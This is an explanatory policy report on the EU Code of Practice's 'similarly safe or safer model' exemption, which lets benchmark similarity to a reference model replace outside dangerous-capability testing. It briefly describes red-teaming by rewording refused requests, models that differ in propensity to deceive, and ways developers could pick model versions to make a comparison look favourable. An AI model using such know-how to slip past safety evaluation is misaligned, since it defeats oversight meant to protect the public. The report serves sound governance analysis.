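# Whether benchmark similarity can replace direct safety evaluation of AI models

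## What a similarity claim says and what it would replace

Before releasing a large AI model, developers usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Thorough testing takes specialists weeks. A similarity claim is an argument that a new model needs less testing because it resembles one whose risk the developer has already accepted, and that earlier judgement can cover both. Companies make this argument informally, and since 10 July 2025 the European Union has had a written version that excuses developers from some of their safety duties.

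Suppose a developer is ready to release a successor to last year's model. It runs both models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virology experts wrote and reviewed, and both get 45% right. Last year the developer gave an outside group a month to find out whether the old model could help a novice make a pathogen, and it released the model after reading the results. This year it wants to skip the outside evaluation because it sees no reason to expect new findings when the score hasn't changed.

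Laid out in steps, the developer's reasoning is this:

1. The developer assessed the old model (the "reference model") and had good grounds to accept its risk.
2. The new model scores no higher on benchmarks that bear on that risk.
3. Nothing else that matters to the risk differs between the two models.
4. So the new model's risk is acceptable too.

Step 1 depends on which model the developer picks as its reference and how much safety evidence it can get about that model, which is difficult when another company built it. Step 2 requires a statistical method for telling a real gap between two scores from noise. It also raises the harder question of whether such scores predict what a person could do with the model. In Step 3, the developer has to look for differences that no benchmark would pick up. Step 4 requires all of this to hold at once and to remain true after release, so someone has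 to write the claim down, check it, and withdraw it if the reference model is no longer considered safe.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these steps into a formal test. In its Safety and Security chapter (from here on, "the Code"), the old model is the "safe reference model", and a new model that passes is a "similarly safe or safer model". The new model's scores must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the old one's. The test covers one risk at a time, so a model can pass for cyber-attacks and fail for biology. Among other relief, a developer whose model passes does not have to bring in independent external evaluators, meaning people with no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer.

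Benchmark similarity can also be used to presume that a model is dangerous. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote for an imaginary developer, does this for biological risk. Three companies had taken precautions because they could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were dangerous in this respect. Under the draft, any model with similar results on biology benchmarks is also treated as dangerous unless better evidence turns up. If that presumption is wrong, a developer builds some safeguards it didn't need, whereas a wrong similarity claim means that a dangerous model is released with less testing than it should have had.

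### What makes one model riskier than another

A benchmark such as the virology test is meant to measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone makes it try, such as spotting the error in a failed cell-culture experiment. Propensity is what the model tends to do. Two models may be equally able to deceive a user, but one may do it far more often. Affordances are what a model's setting lets it do. A model with a web browser and a company credit card can cause trouble that the same model in a bare chat window can't. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a dangerous virus.

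Elicitation is the part of testing in which evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by giving it search tools and several attempts at each question. If they do this poorly, the model gets a low score that reflects their effort more than its ability. Under the Code, evaluators should try at least as hard as the misusers they are worried about would.

With these terms the inference fits on one line. Suppose that the risk R of one kind of harm depends on capability c, propensity p, affordances a and safeguards s:

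R = f(c, p, a, s)

A benchmark score b is an estimate of c. The similarity claim infers R(new) ≤ R(old) from b(new) ≤ b(old). This inference holds only if b tracks c closely enough that equal scores mean roughly equal capability, and if R does not rise as c falls. The new model also has to be no worse on p, a and s. A capability benchmark provides almost no evidence about those three, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

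In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) argued that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model well short of the frontier can still be dangerous. A model with middling general scores may readily help with a cyber-attack.

The way a developer releases a model changes a and s more than almost anything else. With a proprietary model, the developer keeps the parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) on its own servers and sells access through an app or programming interface. It can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, retrain the model to stop refusing, and run it without the developer's filters. The developer can't take those copies back. A proprietary model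 and an open-weight model with identical scores can therefore pose quite different risks.

### What the developer would be skipping

Direct evaluation means testing the safety of the new model itself, and its cost ranges from low to very high. Question sets are among the cheaper methods. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. Even these took some human labour. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 19 scientists with PhDs answered the protocol questions to provide a baseline, and staff reviewed every run that a classifier had flagged for possible cheating with the web browser.

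Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal to pursue on its own. CVE-Bench, an example in METR's draft, has AI agents try to exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In red-teaming, people play the attacker, rewording a refused request or building a trick around it until the model complies. Vanschoren regards red-teaming as indispensable because a fixed benchmark may miss unforeseen harmful interactions, and a skilled adversary may find a way around it. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model without a set list of tasks and look for unexpected behaviour.

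Human uplift studies measure how much better people do with the model than without it, and they are slow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy work through written and multiple-choice biology tasks over two months, while another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming, took on longer coding and agent tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) ran a randomised controlled trial of 153 novices in a working laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Researchers run these studies because benchmarks test a model without a human user, so they can't show whether a beginner could get expert help from the model or use that help through a long piece of lab work.

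The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have had much less time in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and mostly catch the obvious problems. So the "full" evaluation that a similarity claim would replace may itself have been hurried, and a claim that relies on a hurried evaluation of the old model has the same gaps.

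Staff are the next cost. The Code calls for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and its criteria include a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. These teams also need computing time, and engineers to fix bugs that would otherwise make a model look less capable than it is.

Access may be the most sensitive item, and Charnock and colleagues sort it into levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model queries and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluators' own data. White-box access lets them see and alter everything. Deeper access lets evaluators find dangers they would miss with shallower access, but it also raises the chance that trade secrets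 or methods for defeating the safeguards will leak.

A light-weight benchmark avoids most of these costs. The Code uses the term without defining it, but in practice it means a cheap, mostly automated set of questions or tasks that produces a score. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a result on the 107 questions of the virology test that need no images, and describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Such benchmarks are often part of direct evaluation too, but a similarity claim relies on them more heavily. It uses the score only to link the new model to the old one, and bases its conclusion about safety on whatever people learned about the old one.

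There is a reasonable case for allowing this. Expert evaluators are scarce, and a month spent confirming that an update is minor leaves them less time for models that might be dangerous. Vanschoren recommends keeping the costly tests for models that cross a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Under the Code, developers need not duplicate earlier assessments that still fit the risk. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, so the developer in the virology case could ask its outside group for a smaller evaluation.

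### Who the European rules cover

The Code exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The current threshold is more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) in training, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Most small developers train models far below the threshold, so for them a similarity claim is usually an informal argument to customers or to themselves.

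Developers whose models are covered must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to similarity claims. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list, so several of the best-known makers of open-weight models are outside the Code. They must still obey the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that a company that does not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories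 can demonstrate compliance more easily because regulators will treat adherence to the Code as a sign of it, though the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, wherever they are based. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories that rely on a weak similarity claim now risk action by the Commission, where before they risked mainly embarrassment.

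### Three claims that sound alike

Strictly speaking, a similarity claim is the claim that a developer's model is like a safe one. This requires a reference model whose risk someone has assessed and found acceptable, and the two models must match on everything that matters to the risk, including their safeguards and how they are released.

A developer who says only "Our model is weaker than one we tested" is claiming much less. The gpt-oss model card has results that could support such a claim, since OpenAI's proprietary model o3 scored higher than the new open-weight models on both the virology and the protocol questions. OpenAI did not use this comparison to avoid testing; it came from tests on the new models themselves. But being weaker than a tested model doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the tests may have found the stronger model dangerous. And if the stronger model was acceptable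 only because of filters and account bans, a weaker one that anybody can download without them could still carry more risk.

"Our model adds nothing to what is available" is an argument about marginal risk, the extra danger from one more release. The comparison model does not have to be safe. If a dangerous open-weight model is already available, an equally dangerous new model can satisfy the claim even though nobody has shown that either is acceptable.

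The last two are easy to confuse, and the Code has an exemption that resembles both. Samwald and colleagues free a developer from the duty to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the stronger model for free. The exemption doesn't require anyone to have judged the open-weight model safe, so qualifying for it gives a developer no argument for skipping the outside group's month of virology testing.

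## Which safety duties a similarity claim lifts

A developer whose model passes the Code's similarity test can skip that month of outside testing, and Samwald and colleagues excuse it from three other duties too. Two of the three concern the Model Report, a safety report that the developer sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The conditions vary from duty to duty:

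| Duty lifted | Risks on which the model must pass | What the developer still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent external evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Only the risk in question | Evaluates that risk itself |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Only the risk in question | Monitors the model in use |
| Model Report update every six months (Measure 7.6) | Every risk the developer has identified | Updates the report when something important changes |
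| Published summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Unclear, probably every risk | Sends the full report to the AI Office |

### Testing by outsiders

Before release, a signatory normally tests the model in-house and also has qualified outsiders test it. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so passing it for biology removes only the requirement for an outside biology evaluation.

The developer must still do its own full evaluation, because the Code's rules on internal testing make no exception for similar models. It must use state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended testing, and check whether attackers can get round the model's safeguards. In the virology example, the company could use the matching scores of 45% to justify skipping an outside biology evaluation, but it would still have to run its own biology tests. The Code's exemption is therefore much narrower than the informal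 claim that a new model needs no more testing.

After release, a signatory normally gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, including its written reasoning. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. It may not sue them or cut off their access because of their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. If the similarity claim has succeeded for biology, the signatory does not have to give biology evaluators any of this access.

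For evaluators of a proprietary model, the biggest loss is access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can see that the public version refuses to discuss growing a virus, but they can't easily see how good its answer would be if somebody got past the refusal. Evaluators of an open-weight model lose less because they can remove the refusals themselves. The Code accepts publishing the parameters as one way to give access.

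A developer that uses both exemptions for biology might therefore never give an outside biologist more access than an ordinary customer gets. It must still monitor the model, for example through bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), anonymous reporting channels or checks of public forums. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

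### Reports and summaries

Signatories must update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, and each update is based on a new full risk assessment. A model that passes its comparison for every identified risk is exempt from these updates, but the duty returns if it fails for any one risk.

The similarity exemption helps mainly with models that have changed a little. A developer can already skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. If the model has changed enough to undermine the case for its safety, the developer has to update the report even if the model passed.

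An incident involving the model or a similar model can also reopen the report. The Code's definition of a similar model includes the reference model. If last year's model was the reference and turned out to have helped someone grow a pathogen, the developer would have reason to look again at this year's.

Signatories also publish a summary of each Model Report when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the safeguards and risk assessment results in general terms, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer needs no summary. The Code doesn't specify whether the model must qualify for every risk, but it probably must. Otherwise, a developer could use a good result on manipulation to avoid publishing anything about biological risks, and under the Code, signatories are meant to interpret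 its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The same measure covers the safety framework, the document in which a signatory describes how it manages risk across all its models. A signatory does not have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models are similarly safe or safer. Few signatories that use their own model as the reference are likely to qualify, because the reference model would also have to count as similarly safe or safer when compared with another model.

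### Who judges the claim

No official has to approve a similarity claim before the developer acts on it. The developer compares the two models, decides whether the new one qualifies, and explains its reasoning in the Model Report, which normally reaches the AI Office by the day of release. If the Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The interim report doesn't have to include the case for similarity, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the Office learns why it wasn't tested externally.

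The developer has an interest in concluding that its model passes, and the Office has few people to check that conclusion. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of its staff work on AI safety.

The European Commission can still disagree with the developer and test the model. Its *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how it can obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts. The Commission can ask for the source code and weights, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. A developer that used similarity to avoid an outside evaluation could still face one, with less say over who carries it out.

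### When a developer can't find an evaluator

A developer can also go without outside evaluators before release if it searches for qualified ones and finds none. It must start the search early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. It must also agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support.

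After a failed search, the developer must treat the lack of an outside evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the decision was already close, the developer might have to add safeguards or hold the model back. The duty to provide access after release still applies, so outsiders may get to test the model later.

A developer with a successful similarity claim does not have to give outside evaluators access to the model after release for that risk, and the missing outside evaluation does not count against the model in the final decision. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty when the developer compares the new model with the reference model. Once the new model passes that comparison, however, Samwald and colleagues treat existing knowledge about the reference model as a substitute for outside evaluation.

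This is reasonable if outsiders tested the reference model well, but a model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without any outside evaluation if it meets the other criteria. Suppose one company uses a reference model that outsiders never tested, while another spends four weeks looking for an evaluator and finds nobody. Neither company's new model has had an outside test, yet only the second company must count the gap as extra uncertainty. This looks like a flaw in the rules, and a careful developer would make the same allowance in both cases.

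How often searches fail depends on how many qualified evaluators there are, and the public figures give only a rough idea. More than 70 organisations attended a December 2024 workshop on model evaluation, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records that the AI Office selected 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, and 19 took part. These figures don't show how many qualified evaluators Europe has or whether the number has fallen, because the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) also admitted applicants for their work on AI governance, such as prominent white papers, and capable groups may not have applied. The four risks need different experts, so fewer evaluators will be qualified for any one risk than the total.

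At the July workshop, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. Such independence is hard to judge when developers pay for the tests, since an evaluator with only one or two large clients can't easily afford to lose them. The Office published its views in October 2026 and said they might change as the field develops. A strict standard would make evaluations more credible, but it would also disqualify some evaluators, so more searches for an evaluator would fail.

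The European AI Office has also prepared a form for a workshop on "embedded evaluations", presumably evaluations by outsiders who work inside a developer. This might ease worries about leaks, but it would make the evaluators' independence harder to show.

### How the exemption came about

The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

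*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, opposed requiring companies to report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. It argued that these reports would divert safety researchers into redundant paperwork. It also opposed giving outside evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models, because developers were used to admitting a few selected assessors under strict conditions.

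An early form of the similarity exemption appeared in March 2025 in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, developers would need outside assessment before releasing a model unless it could be "deemed sufficiently safe", and would have to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk.

Project DISCO, an industry blog, welcomed the new ideas of a "safe-originator model" and a "safely derived model" but called them unclear. Under the final Code, the new model doesn't have to be built from the reference model, although the terms suggest that it does, for example through extra training. The two models can come from different companies if the developer knows enough about both.

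Whether to require outside testing at all was disputed at the same time. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper in the German register, argued against a requirement. It said that the AI Act obliges developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external testing. It also said that few outsiders were expert in these risks and that there were no established criteria for judging whether their tests were valid, so a requirement would take up scarce safety staff's time for no clear gain.

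The paper proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when three conditions held together:

- the model posed additional risks compared with existing models of its class
- the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks
- the developer could find a qualified assessor

Under these conditions, a large company with its own biologists would have had no encouragement to bring in outsiders, even for a model much more dangerous than any earlier model. The first condition also sets a lower bar than the final Code does, because it concerns marginal risk and doesn't require the existing models to be safe.

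Soder and Oueslati (2025) took the opposite view in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank Interface. They wanted the Code to require outside assessment unless a developer searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Their main reason was that testers of these models have great discretion over their methods, so a company that tests its own model can bias the result. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit and conflicts of interest had undermined internal checks, and noted that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers.

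They also thought that the requirement would help smaller companies. A start-up that builds a product on a large company's model rarely has the bargaining power to demand proof that the model is safe. Small model developers can't hire specialists in every risk, so they would benefit from having more outside evaluators. A firm requirement would give new evaluators the confidence to enter the market.

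The final Code includes Interface's default rule and its four-week search (20 business days). But it adds the similarity exemption, which Soder and Oueslati's proposal would have ruled out.

The better justification for that addition is that an outside team could spend a month on a small update and learn almost nothing. The shortage of evaluators, which industry cites, doesn't justify the addition, because the failed-search rule already deals with it. But if developers use the exemption widely, the shortage may persist, because evaluators hire and train staff when they expect steady work, and each model that passes the comparison leaves them less of it.

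The exemption also fits awkwardly with the drafters' own principle. In the third draft, they wanted to avoid unnecessary use of proxy measures and expected the AI Office to review any rule that developers might get around. A benchmark score is a proxy for danger, and a company seeking the exemption has much freedom in how it runs the comparison.

### Why its use is hard to see

A developer explains its similarity claim in the Model Report, and the AI Office has to respect the confidentiality of what it receives. The Code doesn't provide for a public register of these claims, and the same claim can also remove the duty to publish a summary. A developer could therefore use the exemption for every risk without any public record of it.

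If the stricter reading of the rule is correct, a model that passes for some risks and fails for others should still have a summary. But the summary only has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, and need not list the risks that no outsider tested.

The absence of a published outside evaluation proves little. The developer may have looked for an evaluator and found none, may have a report that the evaluator chose not to publish, or may not have signed the Code. When a company compares its new model with an older one and reports no external tests for a particular risk, outsiders have good reason to ask why, but they can't tell from public documents alone.

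### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office can request information directly from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers evaluating and reducing that risk.

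Some of the questions bear directly on the exemption. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv, whose article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor their models after release. It also asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Neither Euractiv nor Mätzler mentions a question about similarity claims, but a developer that had given outsiders no access because of such a claim could hardly answer the question about access without revealing that.

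It is not clear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received questions, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv links that figure to the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. The requests come before any formal investigation.

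The Office may also hear about weak claims from other people. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An employee who knew the benchmark comparison was poor could report it through the whistleblower tool.

### How American rules compare

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, does not require external evaluation, so it needs no exemption for similar models. When these developers release a new or substantially modified model, they must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. A small update may not trigger that duty, which would give a developer some of the relief it would get from a similarity claim in Europe.

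Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that discusses SB 53 and an Illinois law on AI safety measures, lists annual third-party audits among the ways US state laws indirectly control how companies train their models. An annual audit doesn't depend on the release of a new model, so showing that the latest model resembles the last one would not be an obvious reason to cancel it.

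California has stricter disclosure rules than the Code. A large developer that releases a new model there without any outside evaluation must say so publicly. In Europe, a developer whose similarity claim succeeds can be excused from both the evaluation and the published summary.

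## Choosing the reference model

A similarity claim borrows an earlier judgement about risk, so the developer needs a reference model about which someone has made a sound one. In the virology example, it chose its own model from last year. It might also have considered an open-weight model or a competitor's proprietary model. In Appendix 2.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues limit the choice. A model can be a safe reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

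1. It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. A later model qualifies only if its developer completed the Code's full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the Model Report.
2. The signatory making the claim has "sufficient visibility" into the model, which means knowing enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
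3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A developer can use one reference model for cyber-attacks and another for biology. Within a single risk, however, it must compare all of the new model's scores, such as those for virology and chemistry, with the scores of the same reference model.

### Models from before July 2025

The older-model clause covers most of the well-known models of early 2025. A statement from the day of publication, collected in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. CSET also counts Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 as models with systemic risk. Any of these can meet the first condition without a Model Report. The drafters probably had little choice, since no Model Reports existed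 when the Code came out, so nobody could have used the exemption without such a clause.

An older model meets the first condition by its age alone. If the model is also the developer's own, the Code assumes sufficient visibility. The only real check left is whether there are other grounds for doubt, and a developer that never looked hard for dangers will have found few.

Claude 4 Opus (also called Claude Opus 4) is an awkward case because it is old enough to qualify as a reference model but is also one of the models that METR's draft uses to presume danger in biology. The two uses are compatible if Anthropic's safeguards made the risk acceptable. In that case, it could be a fair biology reference for a proprietary model with equally strong filters, but a bad one for an open-weight model whose users can remove its filters.

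The Code adopts the AI Act's definitions, under which a company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, so a model on sale only in the United States in June 2025 doesn't qualify under the clause. Models released between 10 July and 2 August 2025 are too new for the clause, but their developers did not have to file a Model Report at release because the duties had not yet taken effect. Such a model can't serve as a reference until its developer files one.

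The clause has no end date, and a model its developer has since withdrawn would still be old enough. But the clause becomes less useful each year because a new model qualifies only if its scores aren't noticeably higher than those of a model from mid-2025. It now mainly helps developers of small, cheap models.

### Newer models and the missing reports

A recent model from a signatory such as OpenAI or Mistral AI should qualify once its Model Report has arrived. Recent open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are much less likely to qualify, because these companies haven't signed the Code and Appendix 2.1 requires the Code's own assessment and report. A company that hasn't signed could write a Model Report voluntarily, but it has little reason to.

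There is no public evidence that the Chinese developers have sent a Model Report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight developers with the Code and listed safety frameworks for five of them, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and those three aren't among them. A safety policy is a different document from a Model Report, but a company that hasn't published a policy probably hasn't sent a report either.

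Oddly, this rule can exclude the model a signatory knows best. Suppose a signatory spends two months testing a 2026 open-weight model from a company outside the Code. It can't use that model as a reference, but it might be able to use an older model from the same company, even if it knows the older one far less well. The rule makes more sense if its purpose is accountability, since for newer models it ensures that some developer has accepted the risk and told a regulator why.

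Small open-weight models may also be ineligible as safe reference models. The Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which, taken literally, excludes any model without systemic risk. But the glossary also lists safe reference models among "similar models", which may be with or without systemic risk.

A large model becomes a reference only once the AI Office has received its Model Report, so timing matters when a company launches it on the same day as a smaller sibling. The Code doesn't specify whether an interim report is enough. It probably isn't, because an interim report need not include the evaluation results. The company could avoid the problem by sending a full report on time. It can cover both models in one report if the assessment of one can't be understood without reference to the other.

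### Comparing the candidates

The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself. The model's parameters are necessary but not sufficient, because someone who downloads an open-weight model may still know little about its training data or the incidents its maker has recorded. Where this assumption doesn't apply, the developer has to argue that it knows enough about the model and leave a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

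The Code gives no examples of "other reasonable grounds" for doubting a model. These presumably include a serious incident, a study in which the model helped novices with dangerous work, or a reliable way to bypass its filters.

| Candidate | Date or Model Report | Visibility | Where doubts may arise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own earlier model | Easy to confirm from its own records | Assumed | Its own tests, user logs and incident reports |
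| Open-weight model | Meets the condition if on the EU market before 10 July 2025; otherwise needs a Model Report | Parameters available, but other information may be missing | Copies without safeguards, which nobody can recall |
| Competitor's proprietary model | Likely to meet the condition if the competitor has signed, but the report is confidential | Not assumed, since the parameters are missing | Incidents and weak safeguards that outsiders can't see |

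A developer's own earlier model is by far the easiest reference to choose, but this choice involves the least outside scrutiny because the same company tested the old model, accepted its risk and now decides that the new one is similar. If its staff overlooked a way to misuse the old model, they may well overlook it again. Using another company's model would add a second company's judgment, but that model is harder to qualify as a reference.

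Companies that have already released large models benefit most, because they can use their own earlier models as the reference. A start-up training its first model with systemic risk has no such model, and its best option may be an open-weight model from before July 2025. If its new model scores higher than the open-weight one, the start-up will need outside evaluators, even if a larger company with a similar model does not.

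### At the frontier

A developer whose new model is more capable than all others has no reference model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes such a case. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so OpenAI could hardly call it similar in cyber risk to an earlier model it had rated lower.

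A model like Astra might still pass the similarity test for a risk on which it is no stronger than its predecessors. It could also become a reference model once its developer has accepted its risks and filed the report. The developer could then apply that judgement to a smaller model in the same family with the same safeguards. Under this arrangement, the most capable models get outside testing and weaker ones may not need it, which is sensible provided that the outside testing of the stronger model was good.

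### One version against one version

A single product name often covers several versions of a model, such as one with a web browser, one with extra training in biology and one that never refuses a question, used by in-house testers. A developer assessing a model's risk generally has to consider every version that contributes to it, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards. For comparisons between models, however, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as a single version.

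The developer has to choose which versions of last year's and this year's models to compare. Suppose a version of last year's model that never refuses scored 45% on a virology test. The developer compares it with the public version of this year's model, which refuses 10 of every 100 questions and answers half of the other 90 correctly, so it also scores 45%. But anyone who got past the refusals would probably have a better virology assistant than last year's model. Comparing versions of both models that never refuse would have revealed the difference.

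The rule also prevents a developer from combining one version's low score with another version's strong filters to make a reference model that never existed. A pass for the plain chat version presumably doesn't cover the version with a browser and laboratory software, so that version needs its own comparison.

Versions also matter for the older-model clause because companies often update a model without changing its name. A version released in March 2026 shouldn't qualify on age just because a version with the same name was on the market in July 2025.

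### When developers reuse their own assessments

AI companies update their models often, and before the Code gave them rules, they had to decide which updates needed new safety tests. METR found that nine of the twelve published safety policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. The exceptions were the policies of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, although xAI's relies on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most.

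Early rules on when to evaluate models sometimes used numerical thresholds. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). The current rules of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on judgement.

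Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google DeepMind also believes that the increase could undermine its case for the model's safety.

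The company compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, looking at origin, size, the types of data each handles and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its danger tests, including automated benchmarks. It doesn't have to repeat the full tests, in which staff try to draw out the model's abilities with extra tools and computing time. This is very close to the Code's similarity test, except that it relies heavily on general benchmarks, and a model could improve at virology without improving much on those.

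OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. That includes every frontier model. Smaller models can rely on a larger one through a footnote about models that OpenAI has:

- distilled, by training a small model to imitate a large one
- fine-tuned for a particular purpose
- quantized, by storing the parameters less precisely so that the model runs more cheaply

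If OpenAI has determined that the original model did not cross its "High" threshold, the derived model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

The footnote makes a similarity claim that is fairly reasonable for quantization, which seldom makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning is riskier, because a company can fine-tune a model on exactly the subject that makes it dangerous. The footnote doesn't require a benchmark score to show that capability hasn't risen, so OpenAI's staff could rely on their expectations alone. It also doesn't cover models derived from one that crossed the threshold, so for cybersecurity it would not apply to a small model distilled from Astra.

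Results from a developer's stronger model don't always replace new tests. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models directly, even though o3 outscored them on biology. This fits OpenAI's framework, which lists releasing an existing model's weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment inapplicable.

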